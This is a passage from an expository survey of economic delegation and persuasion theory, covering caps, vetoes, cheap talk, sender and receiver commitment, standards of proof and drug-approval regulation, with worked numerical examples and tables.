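The result depends on the permitted set being an interval. In the earlier example with three equally likely states, 0, 0.5 and 1, the best menu at a bias of 0.3 consists of about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. (The last is higher than the principal wants in any state, but if it were lower, the agent would choose it when the state is 0.5.) If the bias rises to 0.33, the best menu becomes 0.05, 0.61 and 1.05, which is still three actions, all of them higher. Anesi and Seidmann prove that this is typical when there are finitely many states. Where delegation is useful but the principal can't get its ideal outcome, a slightly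 more biased agent gets a higher menu instead of a smaller one. The extra bias still hurts the principal, whose loss in this example rises from 0.002 to 0.006.

He and colleagues show that a principal who judges a fixed menu by its worst state should delegate fully at any bias up to 0.5 and permit only the action 0.5 when the bias is larger, so here too discretion doesn't shrink gradually. Any fixed menu that makes good use of the agent's information leaves the principal exposed to the full bias in some state, so a cap alone doesn't lower the worst-case loss.

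With a veto, the result can reverse. Suppose the president's preferences move towards those of Congress, so that the density of each preferred amount is now proportional to the amount, making $800 million twice as likely as $400 million. The average preferred amount rises from $500 million to $667 million. Congress's best bill now allows any amount from $500 million to $1 billion, instead of from zero to $1 billion. The president has half as much room as before because a veto has become less of a threat. Only a president who wants less than $250 million would refuse the bill, which has a probability of about 6%. The stricter bill reduces Congress's loss only slightly, from 0.167 under the old bill to 0.161.

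Kartik and colleagues prove that when Congress offers an interval, its best interval narrows if each higher amount the president might prefer becomes more likely relative to every lower one. Weaker definitions of closer interests are not enough. They note examples in which the president's preferred amount tends to be higher in a looser statistical sense, but Congress's best interval widens.

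## Handing over the decision or keeping it and listening

To set a good cap, the principal has to know the agent's bias and be able to enforce a limit. If it can't do both, it has two cruder options. It can give the agent the decision right, meaning the authority to choose any action, or it can listen to the agent's report and make the decision itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

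### Why a small bias hurts talk more

In the numerical example, the two options compare as follows, assuming that talk is as informative as it can be.

| Bias | Words the agent can use | Loss from listening | Loss from full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

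At a bias of 0.01, delegation makes every action 0.01 too high, which is a loss of only 0.0001 once squared. Talk does much worse because each interval must be 4b, or 0.04, longer than the one below it. Seven intervals fit, but the longest covers about a quarter of all states, so the principal's action there can be wrong by up to 0.13, thirteen times the bias.

More generally, if the lengths of N intervals grow in steps of 4b and add up to 1, then for small b, N is about 1/√(2b) and a typical interval has a length of about √(2b). The squared error within an interval is proportional to the square of its length, so the loss from talk is proportional to b (about b/3), while the loss from delegation is b². Making the bias ten times smaller therefore cuts the loss from talk by a factor of about ten and the loss from delegation by a factor of a hundred.

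Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, shows that in this example delegation wins at any bias where talk conveys something. With N words, the loss from talk is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

For two words this equals 1/48 + b², which is 1/48 more than the loss from delegation. With more words, the second term alone is greater than b². The agent also prefers delegation, since it then gets its favourite action in every state.

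Delegation is also better for the principal at biases from 0.25 to about 0.289, where the agent's messages convey no information. At a bias of 0.27, for example, the agent's action is always 0.27 too high for the principal, but it rises and falls with the state, which an action the principal chose without information would not do.

Dessein's condition compares the conflict with the principal's uncertainty because a principal that already knows a lot has less to gain from delegating. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the principal knows that the state is between 0.4 and 0.7. If the principal chooses 0.55, it loses 0.0075, less than the 0.010 it would lose by delegating. Delegation is worthwhile here only if the range of possible states is at least 3.5 times the bias.

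### Giving the decision to someone in between

The principal can also hand the decision to an uninformed third party who is less biased than the agent and who listens to the agent before deciding. In an earlier version of the same paper, Dessein (2000) explains that such an intermediary limits the loss of control while still hearing enough from the agent. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and the intermediary's is 0.15. Because their biases differ by only 0.15, the agent can send the intermediary two distinct messages, whereas it could tell the principal nothing. The principal loses 0.043 from the poor information and 0.0225 from the intermediary's bias, or 0.066 in total, compared with 0.083 from deciding alone and 0.090 from delegating to the agent.

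When the agent's bias b is 0.1, no intermediary helps. If the intermediary's bias is smaller than the agent's by a small amount g, the principal gains about 2bg because the actions are less biased, but loses about g/3 because the agent now has to communicate in intervals. The gain exceeds the loss only if b is above 1/6.

The intermediary also has to keep the decision. By Dessein's own argument, it would rather pass the decision on to the agent, which would cut its own loss from 0.043 to 0.0225 but leave the principal with a loss of 0.090. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who can reach a well-informed junior official only through a senior one, and who can limit what the senior may do or permit. If the senior's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's, passing on the decision does no harm. With the same biases as before, the minister sets a cap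 of 0.7. The senior would let the junior go up to 1 if it could, so it lets the junior choose anything up to the cap, and the minister loses 0.054, the same as if it had capped the junior directly.

This fails if the senior is more biased than the junior or biased in the opposite direction. If the junior wants 0.2 more than the minister and the senior wants 0.2 less, the senior won't let the junior go above 0.4. The minister's loss is then 0.083, almost the same as with no information. Liang finds that for some combinations of biases the minister should keep the decision and have the senior relay the junior's reports. A senior with the opposite bias will garble the reports, which can make the junior more candid.

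### Keeping a veto

Giving the principal a veto can lead the agent to hide information. Suppose the status quo is 0.5, the bias is 0.1, and the principal can accept or refuse the agent's proposal but can't amend it. When the state is 0.55, the agent wants 0.65. If it proposed 0.65 only in that state, the principal would work out the state and refuse, because 0.5 is closer than 0.65 to what the principal wants. The agent therefore proposes 0.7 in every state from 0.5 to 0.7. The principal then knows only that the state is in that range and is 0.6 on average. Because 0.6 is as far from 0.5 as from 0.7, the principal accepts.

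| State | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | the agent's favourite |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 (the status quo) |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 to 1 | the agent's favourite |

The action is still 0.1 too high on average, but the error now varies, and the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.0113. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, proved that no veto equilibrium is more informative than this one when the status quo is in the middle of the range. The loss in this equilibrium is b² + (4/3)b³, so the veto raises the loss by as much as the best cap would have lowered it. They also mention a less informative equilibrium, with lower actions in the highest states, in which the principal does as well as under full delegation.

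Dessein found that a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. With a status quo of 0.5, a principal with a veto never has an expected loss above 0.083, because it can reject every proposal. Under full delegation, the principal's expected loss has no such limit, and at a bias of 0.5 it is 0.250.

The result also depends on which states are likely. Marino, in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto can beat delegation at any bias if it makes the agent drop poor projects and such projects are common enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that a similar reversal is possible with any status quo. In the table above, the veto holds the action at 0.5 in states from 0.4 to 0.5, where the agent would have chosen actions up to 0.6. The loss in those states is a third of the loss under delegation, so the veto is better if those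 states are likely enough.

The outcome also depends on the status quo. If it is 0.9, the agent gets its favourite action up to 0.9 and the principal refuses anything higher, which is the same outcome as under the best cap. Lubensky and Schmidbauer credit Mylovanov (2008) with the general result that a veto with a suitable status quo produces the same outcome as the best permitted set, and they show that both parties prefer this equilibrium to any other in this example.

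In one application of the model, patients can refuse a treatment but can't prescribe one. A doctor who earns more from treating more will exaggerate some diagnoses to avoid a refusal, so the patient gets worse information as well as too much treatment. Insurance reduces what the patient pays at the point of use, which brings the patient's preferences closer to the doctor's. In the model, this improves the doctor's diagnoses without raising the average amount of treatment.

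### When the principal should keep the decision

Dessein's principal knows which way the agent is biased. Suppose instead that the agent wants an action either 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower than the principal does, with equal odds, and asks for what it wants. If it asks for 0.6, the state is either 0.5 or 0.7, so the principal's best guess is 0.6 and it agrees. The agent then has no reason to exaggerate. The principal departs from the request only near the ends of the range, never going below 0.1 or above 0.9. Ottaviani shows that this is an equilibrium of cheap talk with a loss of 0.0087. That is as low as the best permitted set could achieve and lower than the 0.010 from full delegation. If the principal knew the direction of the bias, the loss from talk would be 0.031.

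A principal who is unsure of the expert's bias may do best to keep control and ask for advice, because the two possible biases cancel out. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) confirmed that keeping control can be best in this case. Ottaviani expected small biases to favour delegation again if the expert leaned one way on average.

Talk also improves if the agent thinks the listener may be naive. In Ottaviani's example, half of a financial adviser's clients follow any recommendation literally and the other half see through it. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser overstates the right investment by 0.2. The sophisticated clients subtract 0.2 and make a perfect decision, which is 0.1 below what the adviser wants, while the naive ones end up 0.1 above it. Exaggerating more would bring the sophisticated clients closer to the adviser's ideal but take the naive ones further away.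 A sophisticated client therefore does better by listening than by delegating. The presence of sophisticated clients hurts the naive ones, who lose 0.04 instead of the 0.01 they would lose if everyone were naive. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that talk may also be more attractive when senders dislike lying, and then test the choice between delegating and listening in a laboratory.

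Another reason to keep the decision is that the principal may also have private information. Suppose the best action is the sum of two independent numbers, each between 0 and 1, and that the agent knows one and the principal the other. Whoever decides has to learn the other number through talk, and with a bias of 0.1 the principal loses 0.031 as a result. If the agent decides, the principal also bears the agent's bias, and its total loss is 0.041. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) attributes this kind of set-up to Harris and Raviv (2005).

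Garfagnini and colleagues' own model has only two actions, and in it an uninformed principal does equally well by listening or delegating if the bias is small. Suppose a bank gains 1 if a loan succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and success and failure are equally likely. The loan officer gains an extra 0.5 from a success and so recommends any loan with at least a 40% chance of succeeding, while the bank would want 50%. With the simple signals used in the model, 70% of the recommended loans would succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The bank therefore follows the advice in both cases, as if it had delegated. It can't respond to an overoptimistic officer by approving slightly less of a loan, so the officer gains nothing by distorting the advice further. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) also finds that listening and delegating are equivalent when the disagreement comes from different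 prior beliefs and the principal can choose an agent with the beliefs it prefers.

Garfagnini and colleagues show that when the bank has its own evidence about the loan, it does better by hearing how strong the officer's evidence is and weighing it against its own than by deciding the clear cases itself and delegating the rest. Requiring both to approve is worse than either arrangement, because the officer becomes less cautious when the bank also has to say yes. A bank that could commit might gain by promising to ignore some of its own evidence, since this can make the officer apply a stricter standard.

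The comparison is less clear when the agent sees only part of the state. Ottaviani finds that if the agent has noisy evidence, delegating is still better than keeping the decision and listening whenever the agent's talk is informative. But Garfagnini and colleagues report a result by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty that either option can be better, even at small biases, when the agent sees only one dimension of the state.

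This can happen, for example, when neither the car owner nor the mechanic knows whether the owner will soon sell the car. If the owner keeps it, both want the work to equal the state, s. If the owner sells it, the mechanic wants to do a standard job of 0.5 to please the buyer, and the owner doesn't mind what he does. The mechanic would choose the owner's ideal if he knew the owner was keeping the car, but he doesn't know, so he hedges. If he gives the sale four times as much weight, his favourite action is 0.4 + 0.2s, as in an earlier example. If the owner then keeps the car, the average loss from delegation is 0.053. If the owner instead asks only whether the car needs little or much work, the mechanic answers honestly and the average loss is 0.021.

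A principal that keeps the decision can also get more useful reports by ruling out some of its own actions before it hears them. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies a principal whose only commitment is of this kind. At a bias of 0.2, suppose it keeps only the actions 0.29 and 0.71. The agent says "low" in states up to 0.3 and "high" in the rest. The principal would prefer to take 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", but the closest actions it has left are 0.29 and 0.71. Both are closer to what the agent wants on average, which makes the agent's reports more useful. The loss is 0.039, compared with 0.061 from ordinary talk and 0.040 from full delegation.

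## Sender commitment and receiver commitment compared

The caps and menus so far all bind the principal. The agent could bind itself instead, as the garage does when it promises to hand over the printout of a standard test. Who gains from which commitment depends on what the two parties disagree about, and the answer differs across the three games below.

### An agent who always wants a little more

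If the agent in the numerical example, where the bias b is 0.1, commits to a reporting rule before it learns the state, the principal answers each report with the average of the states that could have produced it. Under any rule, the action is then right on average for the principal and 0.1 too low on average for the agent. Vague reports add the same amount to both parties' losses, so the agent's loss is the principal's plus b², as it was under cheap talk. The agent can't reduce the b² term, but it can remove the rest of its loss by revealing the state exactly. The principal then loses nothing and the agent loses 0.010.

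If the principal commits instead, it sets the cap at 0.9 and loses 0.0087. The agent gets its favourite action in every state up to 0.8 and at most 0.2 less than it wants in the others, for an average loss of 0.0027. Both parties prefer either commitment to cheap talk, under which the principal loses 0.031 and the agent loses 0.041, but each would rather the other committed.

This changes once the bias exceeds 0.375. The agent's loss under the best cap, (8/3)b³, is then greater than b², so the agent also prefers to bind itself. At a bias of 0.5 the principal's commitment is worthless, because its best rule is to fix the action. A committed agent would still reveal everything, even at a bias of 5. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare the bias, the constant part of the disagreement, to a sunk cost. No report can change it, so it doesn't affect what the agent wants to reveal.

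*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) studies a sender whose commitment binds only with some fixed probability. With equally likely states and squared losses, even this partial commitment can make both parties better off than cheap talk for any bias, and they can do better still if the commitment is certain to bind.

### An agent who responds too little

Now let the agent's favourite action be 0.3 + 0.4s, where s is the state. The principal still wants s. Their favourite actions are equal on average, but the agent's range from 0.3 to 0.7 and the principal's from 0 to 1.

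If the principal knew the state, it would take actions that are far too extreme for the agent, who would lose 0.030. If the principal knew nothing, it would take 0.5 every time and the agent would lose only 0.013. Partial information falls in between. For an agent whose favourite action is a constant plus α times the state,

agent's loss = a constant + (1 − 2α) × the variance of the principal's action.

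More informative reports make the principal's action vary more. With a constant bias, α is 1 and the agent benefits from this variation. Here α is 0.4, so each unit of variance lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. A committed agent therefore reveals nothing, and the principal loses 0.083.

Kamenica and Gentzkow derived this result for a lobbying group that commissions a study to influence a politician. The group pays for a fully revealing study if α is above one half and for no study if α is below one half. It never gains from a slanted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that this may be because the audience is not fully rational, because lobbyists cannot promise not to distort the results, or because real payoffs differ from those in the example.

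A principal who can commit should permit only 1/4 and 3/4, as with the even less responsive agent in an earlier example. The principal's loss is again 0.021, compared with 0.030 under full delegation, and no other permitted set makes it smaller. The agent loses 0.026, about twice what it would lose if it could keep the principal ignorant.

Cheap talk can produce the same outcome. If the agent says only whether the state is below or above 0.5, the principal wants to take 1/4 or 3/4 anyway. Babbling is also an equilibrium, and it gives the same outcome as the agent's commitment to silence. So in this game each commitment only guarantees an outcome that talk could also produce, namely the equilibrium preferred by whoever made the commitment. Melumad and Shibano made the related point that, with enough disagreement, communication helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party, whereas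 earlier research had suggested that both sides would welcome it.

### The prosecutor again

When the prosecutor commits to an investigation, he wins 60 convictions per 100 defendants, but the judge gets no more verdicts right than if she had acquitted everyone.

Her own commitment doesn't help her either. If she promises to act on the prosecutor's reports, he will send whichever report leads to a conviction, whatever the truth, and if she offers a menu of lotteries, he will choose the one with the highest chance of conviction. Her verdict can't depend on guilt under any such rule, so the best she can do is to acquit everyone. (She could do better by fixing in advance how much proof she requires, but this needs evidence and not just reports.)

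| | Cheap talk at its best for the principal | Agent commits | Principal commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias of 0.1: principal's loss | 0.031 | 0 | 0.0087 |
| Constant bias of 0.1: agent's loss | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.0027 |
| Agent responds too little: principal's loss | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Agent responds too little: agent's loss | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Prosecutor: wrong verdicts | 30% | 30% | 30% |
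| Prosecutor: acquittals | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The party that commits does so for its own benefit, and any gain to the other party is a side effect. With a constant bias that gain is large, because the parties disagree about the level of the action but both want it to follow the state closely. When they disagree about how closely the action should follow the state, they also disagree about how much the principal should know, and the principal does badly if the agent controls that information.

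A principal may gain nothing from the agent's commitment, even when the agent would rather face an informed principal than an ignorant one. The prosecutor, for example, prefers a fully informed judge, who convicts 30 defendants, to an ignorant one, who convicts none. But he prefers a partly informed judge to either, so he commits to informing her only partly, and she gains nothing.

### Swapping states and decisions

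Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk proved in a 2025 *Econometrica* paper that restricting what someone knows and restricting what they may do are the same mathematical problem. In both cases, a designer sets the restriction and a decision-maker then acts. Under receiver commitment, the principal is the designer and the agent is the decision-maker. Under sender commitment, these roles are reversed.

The proof in Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's 2019 version uses a third problem as an intermediate step, which a school can illustrate. The school knows each pupil's mark, from 0 to 100, and employers differ in how good a pupil must be for them to want to hire. Suppose the school offers two tests, one showing whether a pupil has at least 40 marks and the other at least 70, and each employer picks one. This is delegation because the employer chooses a cut-off from a permitted set. The state is how demanding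 the employer is, and the decision is the cut-off.

Now suppose the school instead prints a grade on each certificate, with C for marks below 40, B for 40 to 69, and A for 70 and above. An employer who would have picked the higher test hires pupils with an A, and one who would have picked the lower test hires pupils with an A or a B. Each employer hires the same pupils as before, but the school now restricts information. States and decisions have swapped roles, so the state is the pupil's mark and the decision is how demanding an employer can be and still hire that pupil.

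Each permitted cut-off in the delegation problem is a boundary between grades in the information problem. A gap in the permitted set therefore corresponds to a range of states the designer lumps together, and an unbroken stretch of permitted actions to a range the designer reveals exactly. The theorem holds under standard assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences. In general it covers rules that sort the states into adjacent bands, and some random rules. With squared losses it covers every random rule.

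The prosecutor's investigation can also be recast as a set of permitted choices. In this version, 100 defendants stand in a line with the 70 innocent ones in front, and the judge chooses how many to acquit, counting from the front. She would like to acquit 70, but the prosecutor permits only 0, 40 or 100. Acquitting either 40 or 100 gives her 70 correct verdicts, so if she breaks the tie in his favour, she acquits 40 and convicts 60, as before.

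### Equivalent problems, different games

The theorem matches a delegation problem in one game with an information problem in another. It does not imply that the two restrictions work equally well in the same game, and Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk give an example where they don't. In their example, all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the decision-maker wants the action to equal the state.

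If the designer reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/3, the decision-maker takes the midpoint of the range, 1/6 or 2/3. If the decision-maker instead knows the state but may take only 1/6 or 2/3, it switches from the lower action to the higher one at 5/12, halfway between them. In states between 1/3 and 5/12, restricting information therefore leads to an action of 2/3, while restricting discretion leads to 1/6. To get its ideal outcome, a designer who wants the switch at 1/3 must restrict information, and one who wants it at 5/12 must restrict discretion.

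In the constant-bias game, the equivalent of the principal's delegation problem has a designer who wants the action to be 0.1 above the state and a decision-maker who wants it to equal the state. The committed agent and its principal have these same preferences in the original game. The ranges differ because the state now stands for an action the principal might permit. It can run from 0 to 2, say, while the decision has to stay between 0.1 and 1.1, the range of actions the agent might want. The designer does best to reveal every state up to 0.9 and lump the higher ones together, which corresponds to the cap of 0.9. When told that the state is above 0.9, the decision-maker chooses 1.1. In the original game, states stop at 1, so lumping the same states together would lead only to an action of 0.95, and the agent does better to reveal them.

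The swap also explains why one half appears as a threshold in both literatures. When the agent's favourite action moves 0.4 times as fast as the state, the principal's moves 2.5 times as fast as the agent's. Swapping states and decisions inverts this ratio, so the designer's favourite action moves 0.4 times as fast as the decision-maker's. The designer gains by lumping states together when this ratio is below one half. In the delegation problem, this means removing actions from the middle, which is why Melumad and Shibano found two isolated actions to be best in this case.

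Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk suggest comparing the two restrictions in a given game by translating the information problem into a delegation problem and solving both. They leave open how a designer who controls both information and discretion should combine them.

### How often the agent needs to commit

Kamenica and Lin ask when an agent would do as well with cheap talk, in the equilibrium it likes best, as with sender commitment. They assume finitely many states and actions. Apart from coincidental ties in the payoffs, the two are equally good exactly when one of the agent's best reporting rules under commitment involves no randomness, so that the state fully determines the report. The prosecutor does need commitment, because his best investigation implicates an innocent defendant with probability 3/7.

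To see why, suppose that a rule without randomness is best for the agent, but that in some state the agent would prefer the action that follows a different report. It could then change the rule to send that other report occasionally in that state. The principal normally has a strict favourite among its actions after each report, so a little misreporting wouldn't change what it does. The new rule would be better for the agent, which contradicts the assumption that the original was best. The agent therefore doesn't want to depart from the rule or need to bind itself to it.

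This argument fails in the constant-bias game, where full revelation involves no randomness but still requires commitment. The principal in that game can choose any action, and it adjusts its choice to even the smallest change in what a report means.

Kamenica and Lin apply the result to schools that bind themselves to a grading policy. The University of Chicago Law School sets the share of students who receive grades in each narrow range, and the university's business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. In the model, a school gains from such a policy only if its ideal grading scheme is unfair, meaning that students who are identical in every relevant respect can get different grades.

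If each party's payoff from each action in each state is drawn at random, the probability that commitment is worthless is at least 1/nⁿ, where n is the number of actions, and it approaches this figure as the number of states grows. With many states, the probability is therefore about 1/4 for two actions, 1/27 for three and 1/256 for four.

With many states, each of the n actions is almost certainly the agent's favourite in some of them. The agent can ask for the action it wants, and the principal will comply if that action is also the principal's best on average over the states in which the agent requests it. With random payoffs, the probability of this is 1/n for each request, and it has to hold for all n requests. These figures are for parties whose interests are unrelated, so they are a poor guide to advisers chosen for having similar interests.

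The principal may not do well when the agent doesn't need commitment, either. If 70% of defendants were guilty instead of 30%, the judge would convict everyone without hearing any evidence. The prosecutor would get every conviction he wanted through cheap talk, and the judge would learn nothing.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows that when the other party has finitely many strategies, commitment by either side is worthless if small changes to the best rule never make the committing party's payoff jump. The prosecutor's payoff does jump, because convictions fall from 60% to zero if he implicates slightly more innocent people. The principal's payoff also jumps in the earlier example with three possible states, an agent with a bias of 0.3, and a menu of 0, 0.6 and 1. If the principal lowers the middle action to 0.59, the agent takes 0.59 in the lowest state and 1 in the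 others, and the principal's loss rises from 0.003 to about 0.20.

### Committing to payments

Both sides can also make promises about money. A shopkeeper can offer a refund if a product turns out to be defective, and a customer can promise a technician a tip if a repair works. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies promises like these. The parties make them before the state is drawn, and the payments depend on the action and the verified state. Both parties remain free to choose what they do, the informed party in what it says and the uninformed party in how it acts.

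The results depend on who promises payments first. If the receiver does, there is always an equilibrium that maximizes the parties' combined payoff, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than any in the game without payments. If the sender promises first, the combined payoff never falls below what the best single action would give if the receiver took it in every state, but in some games no equilibrium improves on having no information. When both promise at once, the combined payoff can be lower than in every equilibrium of the game without payments, because each side uses its promises to steer the outcome in its own favour.

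Promises of this kind can replace a commitment to a reporting rule. Geffner proves that a sender can do exactly as well as one who commits to its reports if it can commit to a lottery over payment schemes and see the result privately, and if the payments go to nobody. For example, the prosecutor could publicly commit to a lottery that, with probability 4/7, makes him liable for a large fine if the judge convicts an innocent person. Only he learns whether he is liable. He reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants. He also reports "guilty" for innocent defendants when he isn't liable, which adds 30 more on average. A report of guilt is correct half the time, so the judge convicts, and the conviction rate is again 60%. The prosecutor never pays the fine, because he reports innocent defendants truthfully whenever he is liable.

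## Fixing the standard of proof before the evidence exists

A judge can gain by fixing in advance how strong the evidence must be to convict, because the prosecutor can't choose what an investigation finds once he has designed it. She gains nothing by promising to act on his word, because he can always say "guilty".

Suppose the judge announces, before the prosecutor designs his investigation, that she will convict only if guilt is certain. His old design would now get him no convictions, because only half of its reports of guilt are correct. His best choice is to reveal everything. Out of 100 defendants, convictions fall from 60 to 30, and the judge's mistakes fall from 30 to none. Kamenica and Lin point out that a law against randomised investigations would also leave him with 30 convictions.

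Lower standards give results in between, because the prosecutor implicates as many innocent defendants as the standard allows.

| Probability of guilt the judge requires | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 |

The drawback of the strictest rule is that it requires her to acquit a defendant who is 90% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor expects her to convict at 90%, he will design an investigation that raises the probability of guilt only to 90%. If he expects her to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence, he can again get about 60 convictions. But as long as he believes she will follow the strictest rule and he can prove guilt for certain, she never actually has to acquit anyone she thinks is probably guilty.

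### When no test is perfect

Now suppose the best available test is right 80% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. It points to guilt for 24 of the 30 guilty defendants and 14 of the 70 innocent ones, so a positive result means a 63% chance of guilt. A judge who insists on certainty convicts nobody and makes 30 mistakes, one for each guilty defendant. If she requires 63%, the prosecutor has to report the test as it is, and she makes 20 mistakes. If she requires 64%, she is back to convicting nobody. The best standard is therefore the highest one the prosecutor can meet, and guessing too high is dangerous.

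*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies a receiver who commits to a decision rule before the sender commits to a test. If the judge knows which tests exist, she can name the best one and acquit everyone unless the prosecutor uses it. This also gives her the 20 mistakes, but it has the same weakness. If the prosecutor doesn't have the test she named, she acquits everyone whatever he shows her.

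Suppose only the prosecutor knows whether his best test is perfect or 80% accurate, and the judge considers the two equally likely. If she convicted everyone who tested positive, a perfect test would win him 30 convictions per 100 defendants and the weaker one 38, so he would hide the perfect test. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) shows that the judge's best rule in this kind of problem is a quota with a minimum standard. In this example, she promises to convict 30 defendants in 100, starting with those against whom the evidence is strongest, but never anyone who is more likely innocent than guilty.

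| Judge's rule | Mistakes if the best test is 80% accurate | Mistakes if it is perfect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict at even odds | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Convict at 63% | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Convict only on certainty | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Quota of 30, minimum standard of even odds | 22 | 0 | 11 |

With the weaker test, 38 defendants test positive and the judge convicts 30 of them at random, so she does slightly worse than under the 63% rule. But the prosecutor no longer gains by hiding the perfect test. He doesn't gain by using it either, so the result depends on him choosing the test she prefers when he is indifferent.

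Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the sender partly shares the receiver's aims. In their example, a chief executive dismisses 10% of every division and lets each division's manager design the staff evaluations. The manager may care about the division's size, but the evaluations can't change it, so the manager is left wanting to dismiss the right people. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota is the best rule for a receiver who knows neither the sender's bias nor the available tests and wants to limit its worst-case regret, meaning the gap between its payoff and what it could have achieved with that knowledge.

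If the prosecutor also cares somewhat about correct verdicts, the judge's best quota by this measure is about 22.5%. With this quota, she never makes more than 9 extra mistakes per 100 defendants, whereas she can make 30 if she convicts at even odds. But the quota sets no minimum standard of proof. If the prosecutor had no evidence, the judge would still have to convict 22 or 23 of every 100 defendants at random. A company might accept random selection when cutting staff, but a court could not accept it for convictions.

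### Drug trials that the company pays for

Unlike the prosecutor, whose investigations cost him nothing, a pharmaceutical company pays for its trials and will stop if approval looks too far away. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that tests a drug continuously, with everyone seeing the results as they arrive. At any moment the company can continue testing, apply for approval or give up. It profits from approval whether or not the drug works, while the regulator, acting for patients, wants to approve only drugs that work. Both prefer earlier gains to later ones.

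The regulator approves the drug if the probability that it works rises to a high threshold, and the company gives up if that probability falls to a low one. A tougher approval standard also makes the company give up sooner, because it would have to pay for more testing to win approval.

Suppose, for example, that 30% of drugs work. Approving a drug that works gives patients a benefit of 1, and approving one that doesn't does them a harm of 1. Approval is worth 1 to the company, a year of trials costs it 1/7, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. In a typical year of trials, the odds that a drug works rise by a factor of about two and a half if it does work, and fall by the same factor if it doesn't. Solving Henry and Ottaviani's equations with these values gives the following results.

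| | Company commits | Neither commits | Regulator commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at which the regulator approves | 50% | 91% | 79% |
| Probability at which the company gives up | 7% | 20% | 14% |
| Drugs approved, per 100 | 54 | 14 | 25 |
| Useless drugs approved | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| Working drugs abandoned | 3 | 17 | 10 |
| Patients' average payoff | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Company's average payoff | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

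In the first column, the company can apply only once, which in effect commits it to doing no more research if the regulator refuses. The company stops testing as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve, so patients gain nothing on average, like the judge facing a committed prosecutor. Henry and Ottaviani prove that as research costs and impatience approach zero, the company's payoff approaches that of a sender who can commit to any test. They compare this case to early American drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could refuse to endorse a drug but couldn't demand more research.

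A sender may not even need the restriction to a single application. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender experiments in private and chooses which verifiable results to disclose. The sender can still do as well as a committed sender if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver can punish it with an action it dislikes enough.

In the second column, the regulator can send the company back for more evidence. When the drug has a 50% chance of working, approving it has no expected benefit for patients, so the regulator loses nothing by waiting. It keeps asking for more evidence until the probability reaches 91%. The company expects this and gives up early, abandoning more than half of the drugs that work. Henry and Ottaviani associate this arrangement with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require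 safety data before a drug went on sale. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more.

In the third column, the regulator announces its standard before the trials begin. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that the FDA has been able to do this since 1962, when Congress strengthened its powers after the thalidomide disaster. The best standard in the example is 79%, lower than the 91% the regulator would choose without commitment. Lowering the standard slightly from 91% does patients almost no direct harm, because 91% is already the regulator's best choice given when the company gives up. It also keeps the company testing for longer, which is a real gain. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do at least as well under this commitment as when neither commits.

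Commitment makes the regulator more lenient but the judge stricter. The judge has to rule on whatever the prosecutor first brings her, so without commitment she convicts at even odds of guilt. The regulator can ask for more evidence, so without commitment it asks for too much. If research were free and nobody were impatient, the regulator would demand certainty and get it, with or without commitment. This assumes the company must either keep testing or abandon the drug. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) points out that if the company could pause its research instead, the regulator could no longer force it to continue, and a range of outcomes would be possible.

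The combined payoff in the table is highest when the company commits, at 0.40 compared with 0.22 when the regulator commits. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this ranking holds whenever research is expensive enough, because a regulator acting for patients ignores both the cost of trials and the company's profit. The ranking can reverse when research is cheap and neither side discounts the future much. The combined payoff also counts a pound of profit the same as a pound of benefit to patients, and a regulator that cares only about patients would still prefer to be the one that commits.

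### Why the regulator later wants a different standard

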